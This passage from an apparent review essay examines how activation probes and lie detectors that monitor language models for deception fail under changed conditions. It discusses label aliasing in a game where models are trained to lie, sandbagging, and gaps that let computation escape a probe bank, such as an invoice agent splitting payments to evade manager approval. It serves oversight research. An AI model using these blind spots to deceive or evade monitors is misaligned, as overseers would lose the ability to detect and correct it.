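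Tests under the conditions the probes were designed for would have made the wrong probe look like a good choice. The ordinary attention probe was among the best designs on a set of other classification tasks, where the test data resembled the training data. Its alarms would not have revealed the problem either, because it raised none on long harmless prompts or on most long attacks.

### A change of dataset

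Researchers can also test a probe on the same property with examples from a different source. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect high-stakes situations, in which the model's response could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts, each a single user message. On held-out prompts of the same kind, the AUROCs ranged from 0.885 to 0.996. On 2,984 real multi-turn conversations, every probe's AUROC fell by between 0.20 and 0.28, and the highest was 0.774.

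Bajwa and Poesio report that an earlier study by McKenzie and colleagues reached about 0.96 on the same conversations with a 70B model and an attention probe. Their own attention probe reached 0.755. They suggest that model size explains the gap, but they also cite a comparison from the earlier study in which the same type of probe scored 0.887 on an 8B model and 0.916 on a 70B model. If that comparison is a fair guide, size explains only a small part of the gap, and differences in the training set-up probably explain more. Bajwa and Poesio used a subsample of the original training data and excluded formatting tokens that the earlier probes had read.

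The performance of their deception probes depended heavily on how closely the test data resembled the training data. In the training data, honest and deceptive examples contained the same answer and differed only in the system prompt. One test set had the same structure, and the best probe scored 0.992 on it. In the other, the model played characters with a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed. The best probe scored only 0.706 on that set, compared with the 0.964 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues obtained on the larger Llama model.

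Kumar tested transfer between datasets more systematically. Besides the factual questions, he used roleplaying scenarios and a benchmark of answers that contradict what the model otherwise appears to believe. The table gives the AUROC on Gemma 3 27B for each combination of training and test data.

| Training data | Tested on factual questions | Tested on roleplay | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
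|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Roleplay | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every probe was perfect on its own dataset, but only one of the six transfers was clearly better than chance. An AUROC of 0.15 means the probe ranked a deceptive answer below an honest one about 85% of the time, which can happen when it measures another property that coincided with deception in its training data. Reversing the scores would make this probe useful, but an operator would need labelled examples to know that they were backwards. Experience with a related model would not reveal this either, since the same transfer gave an AUROC of 0.75 on the 12B model.

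Kumar checked whether a poor choice of layer was responsible. Retraining each probe at the best layer for the target dataset lowered the average AUROC by 0.048 on the 12B model and 0.028 on the 27B. This check is weaker than it looks because its starting averages are higher than those in his transfer results.

The difficulty also affects whole language models trained to detect lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) created 12 settings in which models contradicted what they had said when asked neutrally, including sandbagging, flattery of a user's opinions and false accounts of their own reasoning. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie, training them on half of the types of lie and testing them on the rest.

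Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but on other types it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without fine-tuning. Whether a detector transferred depended on surface similarity between the types. A detector trained on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on deliberately bad chess, which likewise involves a false claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on roleplay.

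Some of this loss may come from the labels. About a quarter of them changed when a second model reviewed the cases, and a character in a roleplay who says something false is arguably not lying. The comparison still matters for probes, because these detectors could adjust far more than one weight vector and did not learn a general concept of lying even with that extra capacity.

### Missing textual cues

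A probe that seems to read a model's internal state may actually be detecting evidence already in the text. If a system prompt tells a model to do badly on a test, for example, the activations carry traces of that instruction, and a probe can learn to detect them. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested how much probes depend on such cues when detecting sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

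Filtering might also remove some of the activity that a probe legitimately needs, so the researchers trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. For bias, the AUROC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, compared with 0.89, so the probe was close to guessing when the text contained no evidence of sandbagging.

This matters because operators want probes mainly for cases where the text is not enough. When the instruction to sandbag is visible, a monitor that reads the transcript could find it too. The result also bears on Kumar's probes and Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, since both were trained on contrasts created by a system prompt. Bajwa and Poesio scored only the answer tokens to keep the label from being directly available to the probe, but attention can still carry information from the system prompt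 into those tokens.

### Broader training and better directions

Evidence is mixed on whether more varied training data helps. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer requires both a suitable design and diverse training data, and training on extra styles helped somewhat in Kumar's study. However, Hopkins and colleagues found that combining datasets did not improve detection of new types of lie. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples and was limited to the types of lie in the training data.

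These results may be compatible. Kumar changed the style but kept the questions and the instruction to deceive the same, so a probe could learn that style was irrelevant. Hopkins and colleagues' datasets differed in what counted as a lie, and they may not share a single internal signal. If so, varied training data helps a probe ignore irrelevant features that its builders thought of varying, but helps less with detecting new forms of the property.

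Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for better probe directions within the data they already had. They trained probes on roleplaying scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on sandbagging and two insider trading datasets. They took the top 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and investigated which of these a probe should use.

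An ordinary probe reached an AUROC of 0.706 on an insider trading dataset in which the model reported on its trades. A search that used labels from the test domain found sets averaging 8 to 15 components that transferred much better. A probe trained only on roleplay and restricted to such a set reached 0.929. For sandbagging, AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.832. The activations therefore contained a usable signal, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction for it.

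An operator facing new conditions would not have those labels. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model examine the training examples at both ends of each component and judge whether the contrast between them was likely to apply elsewhere. A probe using the 19 best-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The ratings improved the probe without any test data, but this result comes from one model and one training dataset, and the gain was smallest where the new data differed most from the training data.

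Transfer did not improve when they chose components by how heavily the original probe weighted them. The probe's own weights therefore did not show which of its directions would keep working. The useful guidance came from a separate model that read the examples.

An operator who does find a few missed cases can retrain the probe on them. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) used one to ten positive examples to train spam probes on Gemma-2-9B and honesty probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Using all the available negative examples, rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the AUROC of their five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. Doubling the positive examples with synthetic ones helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many synthetic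 examples as real ones made the probes worse.

The many extra negative examples did not clearly help under changed conditions. When the researchers tested the email spam probes on text messages, they found that the extra examples raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate by 0.031. Few-example training is therefore mainly a way to update a probe quickly after someone finds a failure, and it does not help them find it.

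Another option is to send uncertain cases to a more capable monitor. Kramár and colleagues paired a probe with a language model that read the prompt only if the probe's score fell between two thresholds. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower test error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. But if a change of conditions pushes the score for a real attack below the lower threshold, the language model never reads the prompt. The results for the averaging probes show that some errors may produce very low scores.

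### What unlabelled scores can reveal

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) and *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) both found that when further training of the monitored model degrades a probe, refitting the probe recovers at least half of the lost performance. Studies of such changes provide some of the most direct evidence on whether an operator could notice a probe's failure without new labels.

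*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated the effect of model updates by adding drift to the vectors that a safety classifier reads. At the greatest drift, accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the level of guessing. The classifier's average confidence, calculated from its scores, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had high confidence. An operator checking the confidence of individual cases would have had little reason to suspect most of the errors. An operator tracking the average might have noticed the drop, but could not have told from it whether the classifier had failed or the inputs had become harder.

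Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, used real updates instead. They set each probe's threshold for a 1% false alarm rate and then replaced the model with a newer public version. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. But the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a test of ranking would have missed a rise in false alarms that the operator's reviewers would soon have noticed.

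An operator could detect this kind of failure from the scores, given something to compare them with. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and used the mean and spread of their scores to estimate the new false alarm rate. In one phase of the study, covering many combinations of update and layer, this check flagged 92% of the damaged cases and cleared 90% of the undamaged ones. A general statistical test for any change in the distribution of scores flagged more of the damaged cases but cleared only 54% of the undamaged ones. A shift in the scores is therefore weak evidence of damage unless the check measures something the operator cares about, such as the false alarm rate.

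The check depends on knowing that the stored prompts are harmless, which is information from outside the probe. It also measures only false alarms, and measuring missed cases requires labelled harmful prompts. If the inputs change while the model stays the same, the stored prompts don't help, because their scores won't change. The operator could collect harmless prompts from the new conditions, but that would have been misleading for Gemini's attention probe, which raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts while missing 88% of the long attacks.

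## What a passed validation test leaves undecided

Most of the probes that failed in new conditions had first passed a test in familiar ones. Kumar's deception probes, for instance, ranked held-out answers almost perfectly but failed when the writing style changed. Two different properties can coincide on every case in such a test, and then a larger or stricter test of the same kind will not show which of them a probe measures.

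### Two labels that agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) builds a game around such a coincidence. A system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. Under the game's rules, the prescribed answer is the true bit for an ally and the opposite for a rival. The model replies with a single letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial (L for 0 and K for 1, say).

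| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on ally trials alone. In these trials, the true bits are identical to the prescribed answers, so training a probe for the prescribed answer on the same activations would produce the same weights and offset. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. Even a perfect score on held-out ally trials can't show whether the probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer, because the labels agree there too.

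Until someone catches a model deceiving, operators' labelled examples may well all come from situations where the truthful answer is also the expected one.

On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels always sum to one. Suppose two rival trials have a true bit of 1 and score 0.2 and 0.6, and two have a true bit of 0 and score 0.5 and 0.9. A truth probe should score the first two higher, but this one does so in only one of the four pairs (0.6 against 0.5), for an AUROC of 0.25. A probe for the prescribed answer should score the last two higher, and this one does so in the other three pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. The same holds for any set of scores, because every pair that counts as correct under one label counts as wrong under the other, and a tie counts as half under both.

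Jayabahu checked this on 751 combinations of model set-up and layer and found no discrepancies beyond rounding error. This confirms that the code works but is not evidence about the models. If a truth probe trained on ally trials has an AUROC near zero on rival trials, the same probe has an AUROC near one for the prescribed answer. The low score therefore does not show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

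### Ally-only and mixed training

To test this, Jayabahu taught Gemma-2-9B the game with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The model earned 1 point for a truthful answer to an ally and lost 1 for a false one. With a rival, it earned 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a truthful one. After training, the model lied on every rival trial. The table gives the AUROC for the true bit on rival trials at the final layer, for this model and some others. The Gemma figures are averages over three training runs.

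| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward with other settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

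The true bit and the prescribed answer differ whenever the speaker is a rival, so training a probe on both ally and rival trials includes cases where the two labels disagree. The perfect scores in the last column show that a probe could still read the true bit, even in models where probes trained only on ally trials ranked the rival trials almost exactly backwards.

In the last two rows, the ally-only probes tracked the truth fairly well. Those models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false. Aliasing does not determine what a probe will end up measuring. The two Llama models differed only in technical training settings, yet one produced a working probe and the other produced a probe with reversed readings.

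A further experiment shows how little a validation score helps in choosing between probes. Jayabahu gave an instructed Llama-3.1-8B fifteen system prompts for the game, trained one probe on ally trials under a reference prompt and kept it fixed, then refitted a probe on ally trials under each of the other prompts. Under one of those prompts, the fixed and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, however, the fixed probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080.

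Across the fourteen prompts, the refitted probes' scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the fixed probe's ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. A researcher who saw only the refitted scores might have concluded that some prompts made the model hide the truth. But fixed probes can also fail. When Jayabahu applied fixed probes from this game to a version in which the model had to work out the bit, one fell to 0.282 where refitted probes reached 1.000.

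### How far the game generalises

The strongest reservation about the mixed probes is that the secret bit appears in the prompt, so a probe that recovers it may be reading a retained copy of the input instead of anything the model believes or has computed. Jayabahu also tested prompts that state the bit only indirectly, such as by saying it is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. On an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a computation. But no model in these tests reliably lied to rivals when it had to infer the bit, so the main result has not been confirmed for inferred facts.

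The comparison between the two kinds of training is also uneven, because the mixed probes learned from 700 trials and the ally-only probes from about 350, and the extra trials included labelled lies. Without a comparison at equal size, we can't tell how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The mixed probe also needs labelled lies, so an operator who has never caught the model lying could not build it.

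Similar ambiguities arise outside the game. Jayabahu cites Bürger and colleagues (2024), who found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements also reflects whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separated truth from negation.

Probes trained on contrasting instructions have a version of this problem, because their training data is labelled by instruction, while the operator wants to detect lies. Let d₁ be the rate at which a model lies when told to be honest, and d₂ the rate when told to deceive. With equal numbers of each instruction, the instruction label matches whether the model lied in ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂] of cases. In Kumar's experiments, 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive contained correct answers, so the match was roughly 80% to 85%, assuming the model never lied when told to be honest. The mismatches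 allowed Kumar to see that his probe seemed to follow the instruction, whereas if the model had always obeyed, the same probe would have looked like a flawless lie detector.

### What a clean run of test cases guarantees

Suppose a probe catches all of 3,000 independent positive cases. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher. As a rule of thumb, n positives without a miss bound the rate at about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million would take about three million positives. Sufficiency requires a miss rate of zero, and no finite number of positives would lower the bound that far.

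This bound on the miss rate depends on the cases being independent. If the 3,000 cases are variations on 30 templates, and the probe tends to catch or miss all the variations on a template together, the evidence is closer to 30 cases than to 3,000. Finding no misses in 30 cases bounds the miss rate only at about 10%.

The bound also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose one in ten positives in deployment is of a kind missing from the test set, and the probe misses all of these. Its overall miss rate is then about 10%, even though the 0.1% bound still holds for cases like those tested. The game is an extreme example. A probe that made no errors on 3,000 ally trials would have a tightly bounded error rate on ally trials, but it could still rank nearly all rival trials backwards.

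### Estimating accuracy without new labels

An operator usually has plenty of unlabelled data from the new conditions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can use such data to estimate accuracy correctly for every possible shift. The game illustrates why. Suppose a statistician has the labelled ally trials and the unlabelled rival trials, and must estimate the AUROC of the ally-only probe on the rival trials. For the Gemma model, the right answer is 0.006 if the label means the true bit and 0.994 if it means the prescribed answer. The data are the same in both cases, so any method returns the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

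The operator can estimate a probe's accuracy in new conditions by assuming something about how conditions have changed. One common assumption is covariate shift, under which the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not. Say a probe classifies 95% of short prompts and 60% of long ones correctly, and long prompts rise from a tenth of traffic to half. If nothing else has changed, its accuracy falls from 91.5% to 77.5%, and the operator can calculate this from the new prompts' lengths without labeling them. But this works only if the validation data contains every kind of input that now occurs. If it had contained no long prompts, the operator would have had no accuracy figure for them. Similarly, running more ally trials would not provide a figure for users who claim to be rivals.

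Under label shift, the proportion of positives changes while positives and negatives each look the same as before. Suppose a probe flags 90% of positives and 1% of negatives, and alarms now occur on 5.45% of cases. Then 5% of the new cases must be positive, because 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0545. The operator can then calculate that the probe's new accuracy is 98.55%. This calculation fails if the new positives are of a different kind, as they would be if attackers had changed their approach.

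Unlabelled data can sometimes refute these assumptions but cannot confirm them. The paper's practical method, average thresholded confidence, picks a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it matches the known accuracy. It then uses the share of new cases above that threshold to estimate accuracy on them. This method too depends on an assumption, that confidence relates to accuracy in the same way for the new cases as for the labelled ones. The simulated model updates described earlier broke this relation, because the classifier still assigned high confidence to most of its errors.

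Collecting new labels avoids the need for such assumptions, but it can mean reviewing a very large number of responses. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, reviewers have to read about a million random responses to find a hundred deceptive ones. They also have to recognise the deceptive ones, which may be difficult.

### The missing examples of strategic deception

Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and that without them nobody can test whether a detector works on it.

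A simple reflex can produce the same behaviour as planned deception. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs to give an opponent a false belief. To tell the two apart in an animal or a model, researchers have to vary what the audience believes and see whether the behaviour changes. Few studies do this. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice has probably learned a reflex. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about sleeper agents, and Anthropic left open whether its successful probes would work on deception that arises naturally.

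Roleplay is another source of doubt. One widely used benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to conceal a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its ramrod posture and racing adrenaline, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it commonly guessed an AI safety researcher. A model in this position may not intend to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues have the same worry about the insider trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to test their probes, because the model plays a character there too.

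A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after the instruction "You can stop roleplaying now". The same instruction almost always ended the roleplay in the benchmark above. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity, so a researcher who labelled these claims as lies would be training a probe on honest mistakes.

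The difficulty of attributing beliefs underlies all of these cases. Observers can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they know roughly what it wants. They are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. In ordinary conversation, a model also takes no actions other than speaking, so only its other statements can contradict what it says.

Using a model's written reasoning to label deception helps when the model spells out a plan to deceive. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its plan, and a probe trained on such labels may learn only to recognise language about deceiving. This matters little as long as models need written reasoning to carry out complex deception, which Smith and colleagues think is mostly still true.

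### Deception and mechanism

Even with perfect labels, a probe trained on one set of deceptions would work on another only if the model did something similar internally in both. Smith and colleagues treat whether it does as an open empirical question. Transfer would be easiest if some internal feature were active whenever the model deceived, whether that feature helped produce the deception or was a by-product of it.

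At the other extreme is a hypothetical model that is just a vast table of stored replies. Observers could classify some replies as deceptive, but those entries would have nothing in common for a probe to find. No real model works like that. A somewhat more realistic comparison is a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. The program doesn't need to represent discovered attacks anywhere, because each one can emerge separately from the search. Deception could likewise be a regularity in a model's behavior with no matching regularity in the computation that produces it.

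Smith and colleagues offer the chess program only to show that the possibility is real, and they do not think language models work exactly like it. They do expect simpler, reflex-like forms of deception to have separate mechanisms. Hopkins and colleagues found that detectors transfer poorly between types of lie, which would fit this, although detectors can also fail to transfer when the types share a mechanism. If there are several mechanisms, a validation set drawn from one of them does not test a probe on the rest, even though every case is labeled "deceptive".

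### The case for optimism

Some researchers think that a narrower target reduces most of these problems. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, so researchers don't need to establish why the model made it. For many plain facts, they can find out what a model believes by asking it in varied ways and contexts and checking that the answers agree. Such lies also occur without researchers constructing them for an experiment. For example, Qwen3 models often make false claims about the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, which indicates that they know the facts.

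Smith and colleagues consider lie detection promising but expect the same difficulties in a milder form. An agent can make a false statement as a trained reflex, roleplay makes it unclear what counts as an assertion, and a prompt can still change what the agent believes. A lie detector would also miss an agent that misleads with true statements, though the operator could ask the agent follow-up questions and run the detector on its answers.

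Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that the concern about beliefs affects existing evidence. They surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour so that researchers can study it. In most of the families, there was little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. The developers had generally verified only the behaviour, so both good and bad results from lie detectors on such models are hard to interpret. Cooney and colleagues built 13 replacement models and verified their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. These models give much firmer labels, but they may not represent deception that leaves no trace in a model's reasoning.

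The optimists may well be right that lie detection is tractable, and Smith and colleagues do not call it hopeless. They see promise in studying software agents that act as well as talk, since such an agent can be caught doing one thing and reporting another. They also accept that detectors trained on simple lies might work on strategic deception. But they argue that nobody can currently demonstrate this, and an operator would need such a demonstration before pausing a deployment based on a probe's output.

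### Removing and amplifying a direction

Causal tests get round some of these problems. Besides amplifying a probe's direction by adding a multiple of its weight vector w, researchers can remove it by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Removing the component along the probe's direction w from an activation h leaves an activation h′ with w·h′ = 0, so the probe's score equals its offset for every input. If the model then lies less often, it was using something along that direction.

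Neither test rules out that the model also uses something else. For example, a model could lie whenever the first or second of its three numbers exceeds 1, while a probe with weights (1, 0, 0) and an offset of zero reads only the first number.

| Activation | Probe score | Model lies | Model lies after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | yes | no |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0 | yes | yes |
| (2, 2, 0) | 2 | yes | yes |

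If all the test prompts produce the first activation, removing the direction stops every lie and adding it to a harmless activation creates one, so the probe passes both tests. But a new kind of prompt may produce the second activation, and then the model lies while the probe scores zero. If the test prompts instead produce the third activation, removing the direction changes nothing, so the direction looks irrelevant even though it can cause lies by itself.

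A real direction can also be useful for reading information from a model but poor for controlling its behavior. On an instructed Gemma model, Jayabahu measured how often the model answered rivals truthfully when the true bit was 1. Adding different amounts of the ally-only direction at layer 32 moved this rate between 16% and 93%. The mixed direction, which was the better guide to the truth, moved it only between 37% and 52%. On the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful in the tested range. Removal tests were inconclusive because probes could still recover the bit afterwards. The information was therefore available along other directions too.

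Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place such findings on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusal shows only an association. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, that shows a causal effect on the prompts tested. It does not show that researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect will persist on new kinds of attack. The claim that the model would have refused one particular prompt under a different activation is stronger still, and requires assumptions about what else stays fixed.

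On this view, an interpretability finding generalises only as far as the interventions and assumptions behind it allow. Researchers often word their claims more broadly. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute much of this to loose vocabulary and do not consider the underlying findings unreliable.

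A monitor doesn't need to identify a cause. Smoke detectors work although smoke does not cause fires, and a probe could likewise rely on a by-product of deception. A failed causal test is therefore no reason to discard a probe that detects well, but the by-product has to accompany deception in the new conditions too. Joshi and colleagues respond to a similar argument, that researchers should judge methods by success on practical test tasks. They point out that such success carries over only if it rules out internal explanations under which a method would pass the test and fail afterwards. Success on ally trials did not rule out one such explanation, the prescribed answer.

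Removal tests are more informative about a bank when they fail to stop the behaviour. If researchers remove every direction the bank's probes use, at the layers and token positions it reads, and the model still deceives, then the model has at least one way of deceiving that does not depend on those directions. The bank might still catch that deception in normal operation if the activity it reads happens to accompany the deception. But the researchers have evidence that a computation relevant to the risk could occur without any of their probes registering it.

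## Internal computation that no probe names

A removal test can show that some of the computation behind a deception lies outside the bank, but not what that computation is. It may be unmodelled cognition, which is internal computation that affects behaviour but doesn't correspond to any property anyone has built a probe for.

Most unmodelled cognition is mundane rather than hostile or strange, and the term does not imply consciousness. For example, a language model that writes text in lines of a fixed width keeps count of the characters so that it can break each line in the right place, but a set of safety probes is unlikely to include one for that count. Such a gap undermines sufficiency only if the computation is relevant to the stated risk.

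### Four ways past a probe bank

A new representation may lie in the bank's blind subspace. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes a single hypothetical feature, or pattern of internal activity, that responds to a deceptive promise in conversation, a musical phrase that avoids its expected final chord, a legal exception that gives a rule a new meaning, and a branch near the end of a program that alters its output. People might say that all of these upset an expectation, but the feature could track something more exact that nobody has named. Nobody would then have collected labelled examples of it, and if its direction lies in the blind subspace, it would not affect any of the bank's scores.

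A new representation can also change a probe's score without triggering an alarm. The imagined feature responds to deceptive promises, so its direction might overlap slightly with that of a deception probe. Suppose the probe's score is usually 0.3, its alarm threshold is 1, and the feature adds 0.4. The score rises to 0.7, which is still below the threshold. If plenty of harmless text also scores 0.7, an operator who reads the raw scores won't notice anything unusual either.

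Sometimes a model combines familiar facts in a new procedure. Suppose an agent that pays invoices knows that bills over £10,000 need a manager's approval, that approval takes a week, and that suppliers accept part payments. After further training to pay promptly, the agent starts settling £30,000 bills in four payments of £7,500. Probes for the three facts would return ordinary scores, because each fact also comes up in the agent's ordinary work. The agent needs no representation of avoiding approval, because the harm comes from how it combines the facts.

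Finally, a familiar computation may occur at a layer, position or time that nobody probes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The top reading became 21 about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. A probe for 42 could therefore work well at one depth and badly at another.

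Probes can also miss computation because of where they are applied. In a test where a model came across emails it could use for blackmail, words such as "leverage" and "scandal" became readable as it processed the emails, before it had written anything. Probes that score only the model's replies could miss this activity, though later tokens may carry traces of it. An operator who runs the probes on one conversation in a hundred gets no readings from the other 99.

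A model might also conceal some of its activity deliberately, which would make any of these gaps harder to find.

### Active features and active mechanisms

The invoice example depends on the difference between what a model represents and how it uses those representations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, illustrates this difference in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one circuit leads from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and another leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". A sentence that only mentions the three places would probably activate the same features without that inference. Perfect probes for those features would fire in both cases, and their scores would not show which circuits had run.

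Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated the difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model passages in languages that the text never named, such as Spanish, and asked it to name the language, answer questions that depended on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. They could read the word "Spanish" from the activations at similar rates in every task.

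The researchers then replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model processed the question. The model identified the language as French, and its answer for a famous author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages. The representation was active in all the tasks, but only some of the mechanisms depended on it. The others must have used different information about the language.

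Asking a model how it reached an answer does not reliably reveal the computation that probes miss. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), cite earlier work in which a language model's description of how it added numbers had little to do with the method it used. They compare this to visual illusions that change what people say they see but not necessarily how they move their hands.

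The remedy therefore depends on the type of gap. An operator can read more layers and tokens if the budget allows, and add a probe for a new direction once someone has found it. More probes for single features would not catch the invoice agent. A rule about how features combine might catch it, but someone would first have to think of the combination, as with the mismatches between prompts and refusals that Lee and Kondor studied.

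### The argument from biased instruments

A computation can go unmodelled because nobody has built a probe for it. Pierucci and colleagues consider a stronger possibility, which is that a model represents and uses a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. They call this a xeno-representation. If M is the set of distinctions a model uses and H is the subset that people can interpret, the xeno-representations are M \ H. They leave open whether any exist, and all their examples are hypothetical.

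Pierucci and colleagues start their argument by counting the distinctions a network could draw. If a property is any way of dividing the network's possible internal states into those that have it and those that don't, a network with N states has 2ᴺ properties. Three neurons that are each on or off have eight states and therefore 256 properties. A real model has far more properties than people could describe in practice. But nearly all of them are arbitrary groupings that play no part in the computation, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. The count shows that a model is not mathematically limited to human concepts, but the same is true of any other system with many states.

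Training favours whatever internal structure helps a model predict text or earn reward, whether or not that structure matches a concept people already have. Much of it probably does, but some of it may not.

Researchers start with a defined concept when they train a probe or find a direction by contrasting two kinds of prompt. Sparse autoencoders learn directions without labels, but researchers commonly judge them by whether people can label those directions coherently. A direction that is hard to label may then look like a failure of the method.

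Pierucci and colleagues conclude from this that the research literature is a biased sample. Researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models, but that may reflect what their methods can find. Pierucci and colleagues compare the puzzle to the Fermi paradox, the question of why nobody has detected alien life in such a large universe.

There is good reason to expect a language model's representations to overlap substantially with human concepts, since the model learns mostly from text people wrote and developers then train it on people's instructions and preferences. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. But text also contains regularities its writers never had in mind, and a model may represent them if they improve its predictions. The character count is a mild example because anyone can understand it once it is found, but few people would have listed it beforehand.

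The reply based on human text also weakens when developers train models for other goals. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in human language and were then trained on a reward unrelated to language. The agents still found each other's messages useful, but the messages drifted from ordinary language. This shows that such training can make readable messages less readable, but not that the agents acquired concepts beyond human understanding.

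Another reply is that different models may converge on similar concepts. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that models tend towards a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. However, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found much weaker evidence of overall convergence after correcting for model size, although different models still placed the same items near each other.

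Pierucci and colleagues add that two models could converge on the same distinction without anyone understanding it, which is a fair objection to the argument from convergence between models. Convergence between models and people would be more reassuring, and the paper mentions a hypothesis that the features networks share are especially likely to match human neural responses. If this hypothesis is right, xeno-representations would tend to be specific to individual models, and we would learn little about other models by finding one.

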